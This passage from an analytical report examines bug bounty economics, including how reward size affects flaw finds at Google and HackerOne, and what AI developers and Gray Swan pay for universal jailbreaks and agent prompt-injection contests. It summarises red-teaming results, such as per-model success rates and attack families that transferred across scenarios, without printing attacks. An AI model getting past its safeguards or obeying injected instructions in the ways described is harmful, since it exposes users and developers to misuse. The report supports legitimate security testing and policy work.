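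A large percentage rise from a tiny base also inflates the elasticity of 7.24. Top-tier flaws became about ten times as common, while the elasticity implies that the average payment for one became about 2.2 times as large. If the number of finds were proportional to a power of the reward, the exponent would be about 2.9. That is still a strong response, but an organiser who used 7.24 to forecast the effect of another raise would probably overestimate it.

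The intervals come from redrawing flaws at random from the data, so they cover luck in which flaws turned up. They don't cover the possibility that something else changed in July 2024. Wang and colleagues use several tests to look for a break at that date, and for all flaws together the evidence gets weaker as the tests get closer to cause and effect:

- A plain comparison of monthly averages shows 12.9 more flaws a month, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 22.0.
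- A test of whether two trend lines fit better than one supports a break in July 2024 (p = 0.004).
- A regression discontinuity test, which measures the jump between the two trend lines at the date of the change, gives 13.1 more flaws a month, but its interval runs from −2.5 to 28.6.
- A regression kink test, which measures the change in slope, also falls short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.09).

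The last two tests have only six months of data after the change. If testers need months to find a serious flaw, the effect also wouldn't appear as a jump in July. The same tests give stronger results for top-tier and high-merit flaws, though not for high-severity ones. In a later revision, the researchers compare the programme with the two whose rewards stayed the same and find that the gap widened after July. It didn't widen when they treated one of the others as if it had raised its rewards. Because there are only three programmes, they consider this a visual check, not a formal test.

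Google also gave its cloud products a separate bounty programme in October 2024, with similar rewards. Wang and colleagues count flaws from both programmes in their main analysis. When they remove cloud flaws, which made up about 40% of the total before the split, the increase in all flaws disappears, but the increases in top-tier and high-merit flaws remain. Much of the overall 37% rise may therefore have come from publicity for the cloud programme. The evidence for a shift towards valuable flaws looks stronger, although Google also changed the product categories in the July table, and reviewers may have classified some flaws differently afterwards.

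The comparison programmes show a problem with the overall elasticity. Their average payment rose by 76% although their reward tables hadn't changed, so average payments must also depend on which flaws testers report and how reviewers grade them. In the main programme, each extra top-tier flaw raised the average payment, which lowered the overall elasticity even though the reward change was working as Google intended.

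After Google raised its rewards, its average spending on these flaws rose from about $53,000 a month to $202,000. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in finds, each of the 13 extra flaws a month cost about $11,500, nearly eight times the old average payment. If Google cared only about the three extra top-tier flaws, each cost about $50,000. That may well be a bargain for a flaw with global impact, but most of the new money went to flaws that testers would have reported anyway.

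### Who responded

Veteran testers accounted for much of the rise in valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues compare veterans, who had reported to the programme before a given six-month period, with newcomers, who first reported during it. The veterans' share of all flaws hardly changed after July 2024, but they found many more top-tier and high-merit flaws than before.

Some of this came from people switching targets. The share of flaws in ordinary Google products, two tiers below the top, fell by about half, even though the maximum reward for them rose from $31,337 to $75,000. That implies a drop from about ten such flaws a month to seven. Flaws in the lowest tier, where rewards stayed the same, didn't lose any share. This fits the prediction of Gal-Or and colleagues that experts abandon lesser flaws once severe ones pay enough, while non-experts continue as before.

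The number of newcomers each month stayed roughly flat, and most never found a confirmed flaw. But several who arrived after the change were unusually productive in their first six months, so a single exceptional person doesn't explain the rise. None of these productive newcomers had come from Google's other programmes. Wang and colleagues can't tell whether they were more skilled than earlier newcomers, worked harder because the pay was better, or had left another company's programme.

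The researchers suggest that the crowd contains two types of people. Professionals look for flaws as a main source of income and respond to the size of the reward. Others stumble on a flaw while using a product and need only enough money to make writing the report worthwhile. If that is right, private costs fall into two clusters, and a raise can bring in people from the higher-cost cluster while leaving the number of low-cost finds unchanged. Many more people may have searched even though the number of newcomers stayed flat, because the data include only people who sent in a report and would miss someone who spent August 2024 looking for a $101,010 flaw and found nothing.

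### A weak response on HackerOne

Across a wider range of companies, higher bounties appear to bring in few additional reports. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, analyse more than 3,800 monthly observations of both public and private programmes on HackerOne from August 2014 to January 2020. The median bounty was $367, and the median programme received four valid reports a month.

They estimate how the number of valid reports varies with the logarithm of the bounty, controlling for the programme's age, how quickly the company fixes flaws, and the number of new programmes on the platform. Doubling the bounty is associated with 0.5 or 0.55 more reports a month, depending on whether they also control for fixed differences between programmes. For a programme that receives four reports a month, this implies an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2. The equation assumes that doubling the bounty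 adds the same half a report a month to every programme, whether it receives two or twenty, so this elasticity applies only to programmes near the median.

At that elasticity, an extra flaw costs six to eleven times the going bounty. Sridhar and Ng see this as good news for small companies, because it suggests that testers care largely about things other than money and will work for companies that can't pay much.

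The estimate could easily be too low. Sridhar and Ng use statistical instruments (outside sources of variation) to separate cause from effect for repair times and new programmes, but not for the bounty. If companies raise their bounties when reports fall, high bounties will tend to coincide with few reports. The researchers also have no measure of how severe the flaws were, which they think probably hides some of the response. When they enter the bounty in dollars instead of as a logarithm and control for fixed differences between programmes, they can't distinguish its effect from zero.

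The bounty result seems more robust than some of the paper's other results. A Stanford thesis version, also called *Hacking for Good*, gives the same elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 but finds that new programmes take reports away from existing ones. The published article finds no significant effect of new programmes.

### Why the estimates differ

Google's elasticity for flaws of all kinds is 0.21, close to the HackerOne figure. The large elasticities appear only when Wang and colleagues separate out the most valuable flaws, which Sridhar and Ng could not do. Counting every valid report equally would almost hide the change in Google's top tier, where a tenfold rise added three flaws a month to a programme that already received 35, an increase of about 8%. Average pay rose 177%, so that increase implies an elasticity of 0.05. The type of flaw therefore accounts for most of the apparent disagreement.

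The size of the change probably matters too, but only for some flaws. In the large-crowd model, nobody searches until a lone searcher's expected prize exceeds the lowest cost of searching, and just above that point a small raise can produce a lot of search. Google's new maximum may have raised rewards for its hardest flaws past that point, while most of the variation on HackerOne is between bounties too small to pay for weeks of work. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Google's figures imply that the average payment for a high-severity flaw more than tripled, and the elasticity for those flaws was still only 0.24.

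If testers move between programmes, a single programme's response to higher rewards could look larger than the response of testers as a whole. Google's gain, for example, would partly reflect reports lost by other companies if its productive newcomers had left those companies' programmes. The evidence on how much testers move is mixed. Maillart and colleagues estimated that each new programme reduced the number of reports existing ones received by about 1.2 a month. With controls for fixed differences, Sridhar and Ng estimate a reduction of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.16, which would rule out an effect as large as 1.2.

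Both elasticities include any flaws that testers would otherwise have reported to rival programmes, so switching between programmes would explain the gap only if the best testers switch more readily than the rest. HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng something similar, that the best testers, who have the most options, respond more to price, and newcomers eager for exposure respond least. No study has tracked whether individual testers switch companies when one company raises its rewards. Until one does, an AI developer should expect a smaller response than Google got if its competitors raise their rewards at the same time.

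Both studies also measure finds rather than effort, so they can overstate or understate how much effort responds to rewards. Testers who work harder on flaws that somebody would have found anyway add nothing to the count. In the earlier example where an hour's search had one chance in 100 of finding the flaw, doubling the bounty raised effort by 61% but finds by only about 35%. Hours could therefore respond much more than an elasticity of 0.2 for all flaws suggests, especially if testers have already found most of the easy ones. At Google, top-tier and high-merit finds tapered off later in 2025, perhaps because testers had already found the more accessible flaws, but new AI tools and the addition of AI products to Google's programmes make that year hard to interpret.

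The top-tier elasticity could exaggerate the response in effort, because a veteran who switches from ordinary products to the top tier adds to the count of valuable flaws without working more hours. Some of the increase in high-merit reports may also come from better writing, since Google's reviewers consider the quality of a report when they set the reward. Neither study has data on hours. In a search for universal jailbreaks, testers may find none before or after a raise in rewards, in which case the count of finds can't show whether effort changed, and the organiser would have to look at how many testers join and how many hours they work.

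## What AI bounty programmes pay and how much effort they draw

Organisers of AI programmes seldom publish how many testers join or how long they work, but most publish their terms, which largely fix the quantities in the models. The top reward and the way later finders of a flaw are treated determine the prize. The definition of success determines how hard the flaw is to find, and the entry rules determine the size of the crowd. Free access to the AI model and a long testing period make it easier to take part.

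### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks. Google's programme for abuse of its AI products excluded jailbreaks, and Meta paid only for privacy and security flaws. The same month, OpenAI opened a bounty for universal jailbreaks of its ChatGPT agent (*Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025).

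Anthropic's top reward has more than doubled since 2024, when its private programme offered up to $15,000. In May 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased safeguards (Anthropic, 2025). That programme closed on May 18, and four days later Anthropic began moving its testers to a new programme on its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated March 2026, offers up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak and sets no closing date.

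OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first tester who got the model to answer ten questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), announced in April, kept the $25,000 reward but cut the questions to five and dropped the $10,000 prize. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the bounty an ongoing private programme that moves to each new model.

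| Programme | Top reward | Payment rule | Entry | Test | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $15,000 | Depends on success rate | By invitation | Ten questions | Two months |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | $20,000 | First finder, plus $10,000 for the first to pass by any means | Open to anyone | Eight questions | One week |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $25,000 | Verified universal jailbreaks | By invitation | Many topics related to weapons of mass destruction | Until May 18 |
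| Anthropic, March 2026 terms | $35,000 | Each novel find, on a sliding scale | By application | A set of biological questions | Ongoing |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, 2025 | $25,000 | First finder, plus $10,000 for the first team to use several prompts | By application | Ten questions | From September 16 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | $25,000 | First finder, with discretionary partial awards | Vetted testers and applicants | Five questions | Until July 27 |
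| OpenAI, July 2026 | $50,000 | Universal jailbreak, with discretionary partial awards | By application | A preset biosafety challenge | Ongoing |

Anthropic also pays for jailbreaks that get its model Fable to help with hacking. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, describes the bounty, which the company opened on HackerOne. Anthropic grades each report on how widely known the technique is, how easily someone could turn it into a working tool, and how many of the model's capabilities it unlocks. A tester can judge some of this in advance, but probably not how widely known the technique is.

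### What the terms mean for a tester

OpenAI's April terms closely resemble the single-prize game in the *Crowdsearch* model, because only the first finder could claim the $25,000. Anthropic's 2026 terms exclude duplicates but pay again for a different technique. A first-finder rule reduces a tester's chance of earning the reward more when the flaw is easier to find. Suppose 50 testers each have a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and all would use different techniques. Each then has a 1% chance of earning Anthropic's reward, compared with 0.79% under a first-finder rule. If each tester's chance of a find is 10%, the first-finder rule cuts the chance of earning the reward from 10% to 2%. OpenAI did not say in July whether the $50,000 would still go only to the first finder.

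Partial awards help testers who expect to succeed only partly. Anthropic's sliding scale follows an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and OpenAI grants smaller sums at its discretion, so testers can't work out the amount of either award beforehand. OpenAI's 2025 second prize of $10,000 was easier to assess because its terms specified both the sum and the condition for winning it.

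The number of questions can matter as much as the reward. If a technique works on each question with 80% probability, independently of the others, it has an 11% chance of passing ten questions and a 33% chance of passing five. OpenAI's cut from ten questions to five would then triple the chance of winning with that technique. The real effect is probably smaller, because a technique that works on one biology question tends to work on similar ones. OpenAI also required testers to succeed from a fresh chat without triggering its moderation system, which they may find harder than the questions.

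Both companies choose who takes part. Anthropic said in 2025 that it limited entry so it could give testers timely feedback. OpenAI asks applicants for their affiliation and experience. Such screening keeps out people who would waste reviewers' time, but it can also exclude skilled amateurs. For example, the best performer on Gray Swan's original public platform was a lawyer from Melbourne (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*), whose application to a screened programme might not have looked promising.

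Anthropic gives its testers free access to a copy of its latest model and safeguards. Because the programme is ongoing, testers can apply what they learn about how the safeguards behave to several releases. In May 2025, someone new to the programme had less than three weeks to make the effort of learning this worthwhile.

### OpenAI's bounties for other flaws

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, excludes jailbreaks and leaves them to the private campaigns. It covers AI agents that an attacker can hijack, leaks of proprietary information about how the models reason, and ways around account restrictions. For flaws outside its list, OpenAI may pay if a report shows a direct path to harm and specific steps that would fix the problem. A universal jailbreak often has no such fix short of retraining the safeguards, which may be one reason OpenAI handles jailbreaks separately.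 Quinn, reporting for the news site DIGIT, gives the top reward as $7,500, less than a sixth of what OpenAI now offers for a universal jailbreak in biology.

OpenAI pays much more for conventional security flaws in its products, and some testers can choose between the two kinds of work. In March 2025 it raised the maximum reward for these flaws from $20,000 to $100,000 (ITPro, *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*). In November 2026 it raised most of the lower rewards. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of $30,000. An exceptional one can still earn $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses.

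Those bonuses multiply one another. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives multipliers of 1.30 for flaws in recently launched features and 1.15 for high-quality reports. The published total of $171,925 implies another 1.15 for testers in the highest tier of the company's loyalty scheme. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* repeats OpenAI's example of a flaw whose reward rises nearly eightfold, from $6,500 to $51,577. The new figure is $30,000 with all three bonuses applied. A newcomer who sent in an ordinary report of a comparable flaw in an older feature would get up to $30,000, or 4.6 times the old reward.

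If OpenAI's testers responded as Google's did for high-severity flaws, a fourfold rise in rewards would increase reports of such flaws by about 70%. OpenAI also promised to pay the difference on bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. Those payments can't have drawn any extra effort, because the testers had already done the work, but they may reassure anyone tempted to hold back a report until rewards go up.

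Testers can receive much less than the maximum reward. Before the November rise, OpenAI paid the firm Parameter Labs $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats, Punto Informatico reports, although the top reward for that kind of flaw was already $100,000. A tester who knew of such cases would decide how much effort to put in based on the smaller figure.

### How Gray Swan divides its prize money

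Gray Swan's contest of March and April 2025 combined the three kinds of competition that theorists usually study separately. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* describes how the company planned to divide the $171,800. A "break" means that one participant got a given model to misbehave in a given way.

| Part of the prize | Amount | Share | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | 50% | Paid by rank in total breaks, with ties going to the faster participant |
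| Shared pools | $45,000 | 26% | Divided in proportion to breaks |
| First-break bounties | $25,800 | 15% | $300 to the first person to complete a week's targets on a model |
| Needless refusals | $10,000 | 6% | $500 each to the 20 people who found the most |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | 3% | $100 each to the first 50 new participants with a break |

The shared pools work like a lottery contest, except that each tester receives a guaranteed share of the money instead of a chance at all of it. In Gray Swan's example, a $15,000 pool split among 3,000 breaks pays $5 per break. At 15,000 breaks, the most that the rules count, each would be worth $1. The company paid only participants who had earned at least $100 in total, so someone relying on a shared pool would have needed 20 breaks at $5 each or 100 at $1 each. The leaderboards are closer to an all-pay contest, though luck still matters, and the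 first-break bounties are a race.

Even without a list of winners, these rules show that the winnings were concentrated. The four leaderboards had 240 paid places between them, so half the money went to at most 12% of the almost 2,000 entrants. The true share was probably well below 12%, because the leading contestants could place in several weeks and again in the overall ranking. The newcomers' prize spread 3% of the money over 50 people, presumably to encourage some of them to stay.

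Kahn reports that Gray Swan's newest contest opened on October 20, 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and with new scenarios each week until November 2. Gray Swan had awarded only slightly more than that in all its contests up to about August 2025. Other companies are recruiting from the same pool of testers. The security firm CrowdStrike, for instance, offered $100,000 in its September contest, *Agents of Chaos* (2026).

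Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. Contestants in 2024 only had to fool a chatbot, while attacking an agent takes more technical skill and preparation. In the entry model, this means that nearly everyone has to put in more effort and many are less likely to find a failure, so an organiser has to offer more to get the same amount of search. The larger prize is consistent with this, though sponsors may simply value the results more than they did. Gray Swan has also added beginner challenges, which should make the skills easier to learn.

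### Entry and effort on record

Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 has the fullest published record. For one week, anyone could try to get a protected version of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* web page (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and roughly 3,700 hours of work. Four participants passed all eight levels, all in the last two days, and one of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

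Anthropic opened its jailbreak challenge on February 3 with no cash prize. Two days later it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. After the challenge, the other two successful entrants shared another $25,000 from Anthropic. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the winners as four teams, which together received $55,000.

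That averages about $162 per participant and $15 per hour. But testers deciding whether to continue could count on only the $30,000 Anthropic had announced, which averages $88 per participant and $8 per hour. Nearly 99% of participants earned nothing.

Anthropic's earlier private programme drew fewer people, but each spent longer on it. Of the 405 people invited, 183 became active, and none earned the full $15,000. Sharma and colleagues' estimate of 4,720 hours in total works out at 26 hours each, with a range from 18 to 41. Anthropic's web page gives the more cautious figure of over 3,000 hours.

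Gray Swan held another large contest in attacking AI agents, this one on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people competed over three weeks for $40,000. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

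| Programme | Testers | Prize money per tester | Attempts per tester | Hours per tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, private, 2024 | 183 active | No average available | No count available | 26 |
| Anthropic, public, February 2025 | 339 | $162 | 885 | 11 |
| Gray Swan, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About $86 | About 900 | No estimate available |
| Gray Swan, indirect prompt injection | 464 | $86 | 585 | No estimate available |

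Both Gray Swan contests paid about $86 per participant, though one had more than four times the prize money of the other. The large-crowd model could explain this, since it predicts that people keep entering until the average prize falls to some common level. Two contests are too few to confirm that, and they differed in length and number of tasks. The October 2026 contest could test it further. Its $300,000 would average $86 per participant only if nearly 3,500 people entered. A much higher average would support Fredrikson's view that capable testers have become scarce.

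Participants in Anthropic's public challenge sent about 81 messages an hour. At that pace, the 464 contestants in the smaller contest would have worked about 3,400 hours in total for $12 an hour, and the almost 2,000 in the larger contest about 22,000 hours for $8 an hour. An attempt on an agent probably takes longer than a message to a chatbot, so the true hourly pay was probably lower.

Dziemian and colleagues also found that successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts. This lends limited support to the search model in which every hour of work has the same chance of finding a flaw, because new scenarios arrived in waves and contestants could reuse whatever had already worked. Contestants succeeded once in about 12 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and once in about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, compared with an average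 of 21,000 across all 13 models. Contestants didn't know the models' names but could switch freely between them, so some may have given up on Claude Opus 4.5 because their attempts kept failing.

A few people had a large influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues say that contributions followed a Pareto distribution, in which a small minority accounts for much of the total. They also identified five families of attacks that worked in several scenarios with only small changes. One person supplied every attack in the largest family, which had 63 successes across 21 scenarios and nine models, and three other people each supplied a whole family.

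### What the averages hide

An average of $15 an hour is weak evidence of how much any one tester valued an hour of their time. The 3,700 hours in Anthropic's public challenge could have come from 339 people who each worked for 11 hours, or from 300 who each worked for three hours and 39 who each worked for 72. If all four winners were among those 39, about 10% of that group won and the group earned about $20 an hour on average, while the other 300 people earned nothing. Anthropic's published totals are consistent with both cases, but a higher prize would probably have very different effects in each.

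Even a full list of hours would not show what each tester gave up to take part. Suppose Ana gives up consulting work that pays $60 an hour, and thinks that 20 hours of effort will give her a 10% chance at $20,000. She expects to earn $100 an hour, so she should enter. Ben has no realistic chance of winning, but he enjoys the puzzle and would otherwise spend the evening playing games. Both count as participants, and if neither wins, both earn nothing. If Anthropic halved the prize, Ana would leave because her expected earnings would fall to $50 an hour, while Ben would stay.

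Participants are also a selected group, since people whose costs were too high don't appear in the data. In the entry model, given the $30,000 Anthropic announced, an average entrant with realistic expectations would have had a net cost of at most $88. Eleven hours of skilled work normally costs far more than that, so many entrants must have enjoyed the work, hoped for something besides the prize, or overestimated their chances. Those who began before February 5 started without any promise of money.

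The challenge produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a tester today would earn an average of about $9 an hour from Anthropic's $35,000 reward or $14 an hour from OpenAI's $50,000, ignoring partial awards. It would take a reward of $185,000 to reach $50 an hour. These figures rest on a single find, so they could be several times too high or too low. The challenge was also easier than real misuse in some respects, since Anthropic gave participants instant automated grading and left the safeguards unchanged all week. An exceptional tester might do ten times better than average and find $50,000 well worth pursuing, but for most others the reward alone wouldn't justify the time.

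If a tester's time is worth $50 an hour, the private programme's average of 26 hours would cost about $1,290. To break even, a tester would have needed an 8.6% chance of winning the $15,000 reward of 2024. The chance needed falls to 3.7% at $35,000 and 2.6% at $50,000. Higher rewards therefore attract testers with a lower chance of success, but only if their chances have fallen by a smaller proportion than the break-even chance. Developers have been strengthening their safeguards throughout.

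### Missing figures

Developers publish less about their private bounties than Anthropic published about its one-week challenge. Anthropic's current terms and OpenAI's announcements set out rewards and conditions, but not how many people have joined, how many hours they have worked or how much the companies have paid. Anthropic's testers can't publish these figures themselves without permission, because their confidentiality agreement lets them disclose almost nothing beyond the programme's existence and their own participation.

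Anthropic's web page gives only the total hours for its two programmes, not how those hours were divided among testers. Dziemian and colleagues count attempts instead of hours, and 600 attempts can take anywhere from an afternoon of quick variations to weeks of thought.

People who try and leave are even harder to count. Anthropic counted 45% of its invited testers as active in 2024, which in the entry model puts the cost threshold slightly below the invited group's median cost. The other 222 people may never have logged in, or they may have looked at the safeguards for an hour and decided they had no chance. The public challenge's count of 339 may also omit anyone who failed the first question, since a chart on the same page shows 339 as the number of people who passed it.

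The number of teams that register for a contest is a poor measure of effort. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) reports that 163 teams signed up for an older contest to build defences for language models or to break other teams' defences, and 35 teams broke at least one defence. The remaining 128 include teams that only built defences, teams that attacked and failed, and teams that never started.

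Figures for rejected reports exist mainly where software judges them. Dziemian and colleagues' contestants submitted 67,634 attempts, and the judges rejected 87% of them. Anthropic estimated that a better automated grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions to its public challenge. Those testers lost very little when a submission failed, because they got an answer at once and could try again. In a private bounty, a tester may wait for staff to review a long report, and neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's give a rejection rate.

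OpenAI probably already holds the most useful data on how rewards affect the search for universal jailbreaks. On July 9, 2026, it doubled its bounty, including for GPT-5.5, which testers could keep attacking until July 27. For those 18 days, it offered twice as much as before for the same kind of flaw in the same model. Daily counts of active testers and their hours from before and after the change would show how effort responded, even if nobody found anything. These counts would need careful interpretation, because OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to testers at the same time and some of them may have switched to it. OpenAI's announcement of the higher reward included none of these counts.

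## The costs of reporting and the risk of rejection

In the entry and race models, whoever wins the contest for a flaw automatically collects the bounty. In a real programme, a tester who finds a flaw can only submit a claim, which the organiser may reject or pay at less than the advertised rate. According to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, one security company's public programme has paid for 1,343 flaws out of 7,091 reports (19%) since December 2017. Many of the unpaid reports were presumably careless, so a careful tester can expect better odds.

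### From a find to a payment

A tester who finds a flaw must first reproduce it and record the inputs and outputs, then write a report that a stranger can follow. The organiser's staff check whether the programme covers that kind of flaw, try to reproduce it, and look for earlier reports of the same problem. If the report passes these checks, they grade the flaw's severity and decide what to pay.

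Write r for the cost of proving and reporting a flaw, a for the chance that the organiser accepts the report, and A for the average award for an accepted one. A find is then worth aA − r, and a lone tester with find probability q and search cost c should search only if

q(aA − r) > c.

In the large-crowd example, a lone tester spent $1,000 searching for a 10% chance at a $25,000 bounty, which was worth $2,500 on average. The table applies invented but moderate assumptions about what happens after the tester finds a failure.

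| Stage | Assumption | Value of a find after this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Headline reward | The maximum | $25,000 |
| Severity grade and award | Accepted reports earn 60% of the maximum on average | $15,000 |
| Scope check | 80% pass | $12,000 |
| Reproduction by staff | 80% pass | $9,600 |
| Duplicate check | 75% are new to the organiser | $7,200 |
| Proof and write-up | 12 hours at $50 | $6,600 |

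A 10% chance of $6,600 is worth $660, so the tester should stay out. The organiser would have to advertise a bounty of about $37,000 for this tester to break even. In the large-crowd model, the $25,000 bounty would attract no searchers, compared with 22 when payment was automatic. The duplicate check covers only flaws the organiser already knew about, because the model accounts separately for the risk of losing to another tester.

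Proving that a flaw is exploitable can be the most awkward stage of reporting it. Oyama and colleagues cite GitGuardian, a security firm that reported leaked private keys. Reviewers demanded evidence that someone could exploit the keys, which GitGuardian could have supplied only by carrying out a real attack. They closed its reports without paying.

### Why AI flaws are harder to get accepted

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a flaw may fail to appear when a reviewer looks for it. Suppose reviewers run a tester's method ten times and accept it if it works at least five times. A method that works 60% of the time would pass this check 83% of the time, and one that works 40% of the time would pass 37% of the time. With a hundred runs and the same 50% standard, the figures would be about 98% and 3%. More runs make acceptance much more predictable, and they take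 little effort if software can judge the answers.

Software can't always judge reports of AI failures, because the harm often lies in what the model says. A reviewer can confirm that an attacker ran a command on a server, but has to form an opinion about whether an answer is detailed and accurate enough to be dangerous. The tester has to guess what the reviewer will conclude before deciding how long to search.

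Many companies avoid the problem by excluding such failures from their disclosure policies, which set out which flaws outsiders may report, how to report them and whether the company pays. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. It found no public reporting channel at 96 of them, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws at all.

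Piao and colleagues count 46 companies that explain how to report AI flaws and 115 whose policies don't address them. Of the other 103, 96 have no reporting channel and seven refuse AI reports. That makes 53 companies that mention AI flaws, including the seven that refuse reports, but they count 48 elsewhere in the paper, so its smaller figures are probably approximate. The next table shows how often the policies explicitly include or exclude some common kinds of flaw.

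| Kind of AI flaw | Times included | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without proper authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Companies most readily accept reports of AI flaws that they can treat as ordinary security breaches. Among the companies that gave reasons for excluding some flaws, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five said such failures don't recur reliably, and two said they couldn't patch them. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

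These counts cover public policies up to August 2025, so they show what a tester without an invitation faces. They leave out private programmes, which include most of the bounties for universal jailbreaks. If a policy doesn't address AI, the tester can't estimate the chance that a report will be accepted. For example, Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy, even though it had patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code.

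Published pay scales are rare too. Piao and colleagues found only 33 programmes that disclosed their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale as for other flaws, nine generally paid more for AI flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

Testers may also have to do a lot of unpaid paperwork to report one flaw. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Testers who find a jailbreak that works on several developers' models have to report it to each developer separately, and the researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

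The experts disagreed about how much information a form should require. People who report flaws preferred short forms, while those who receive reports needed details such as the model's version and whether the tester reached it through a website or another company's product. Longpre and colleagues built a system with six required fields that can send one report to many recipients. They have feedback from users of early prototypes but no data yet on whether the system leads people to report more flaws. Easier forms should reduce r for a tester who has found a real flaw, but they also reduce the effort of sending worthless reports.

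### Why testers send in unchecked reports

Organisers bear the cost of reading a worthless report, and the sender usually pays nothing. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016) model this mismatch in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*. In the model, testers spend time t looking for possible flaws and time v checking whether those are real. They discard any that prove false and report all the others, including those they haven't checked.

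If a search turns up D(t) possible flaws, a share Φ of them are real, the bounty is b and an hour is worth W to the tester, then the tester's gain is

bΦD(t) − W(t + v).

A tester submits ΦD(t) real flaws however much checking they do. Checking only removes false reports, and the tester loses nothing by submitting those, so the best choice is always to do no checking (v = 0). A higher bounty doesn't change this, because it increases real and false reports in the same proportion.

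In the researchers' main example, scaled to dollars, a real flaw is worth $10,000 to the organiser, each report costs $1,000 to process, and one possible flaw in five is real. With no rule against false reports, the best bounty is $2,070 and four reports in five are false. Laszka and colleagues then keep that bounty and try three rules:

- Accepting reports only from testers with a high enough share of valid ones improves the organiser's net gain by up to 70%.
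- Capping the number of reports per tester improves it by up to 55%, but a badly chosen cap can leave the organiser worse off than no rule.
- Deducting money for each invalid report improves it by up to 69%.

Their formulas imply that testers start checking once the deduction exceeds about $63 and check everything once it reaches about $173. Both are far below the $1,000 processing cost because these testers can check quickly. When the researchers add a group that checks more slowly and let the organiser choose the bounty again, the best improvements are 31% for the accuracy rule, 13% for the cap and 52% for the deduction. The deduction works best because each tester can decide how much checking is worthwhile.

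However, checking takes time, which makes searching less profitable. The same formulas imply that testers who check everything report 29% fewer real flaws at the same bounty. Requiring checks is still worthwhile for the organiser when a real flaw is worth $10,000, but if it were worth more than about $17,000 and the bounty stayed the same, the organiser would do better without the requirement. An AI developer that places a very high value on finding a universal jailbreak should therefore be wary of making testers check everything unless it also pays them more.

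Platforms have used such rules for years. HackerOne reported that 54% of submissions were invalid before it took measures in 2015, and that accuracy requirements and caps helped reduce the share to around 25%. These figures don't measure how many valid reports the rules also discouraged.

### Machine-written reports and the end of curl's bounty

Language models have made a plausible report almost free to write. In the worked example, accepted reports earned $15,000 on average and took $600 of work, so a tester would send one only if its chance of acceptance was above 4%. If a report costs $5 to produce, that threshold falls to one in 3,000.

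Bugcrowd runs bounty programmes for other organisations. In March 2026, the number of reports awaiting its review grew by 334% in three weeks. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* attributes almost all of the growth to low-quality submissions. OpenAI is one of Bugcrowd's clients, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, so the problem could also affect AI developers, not just makers of ordinary software.

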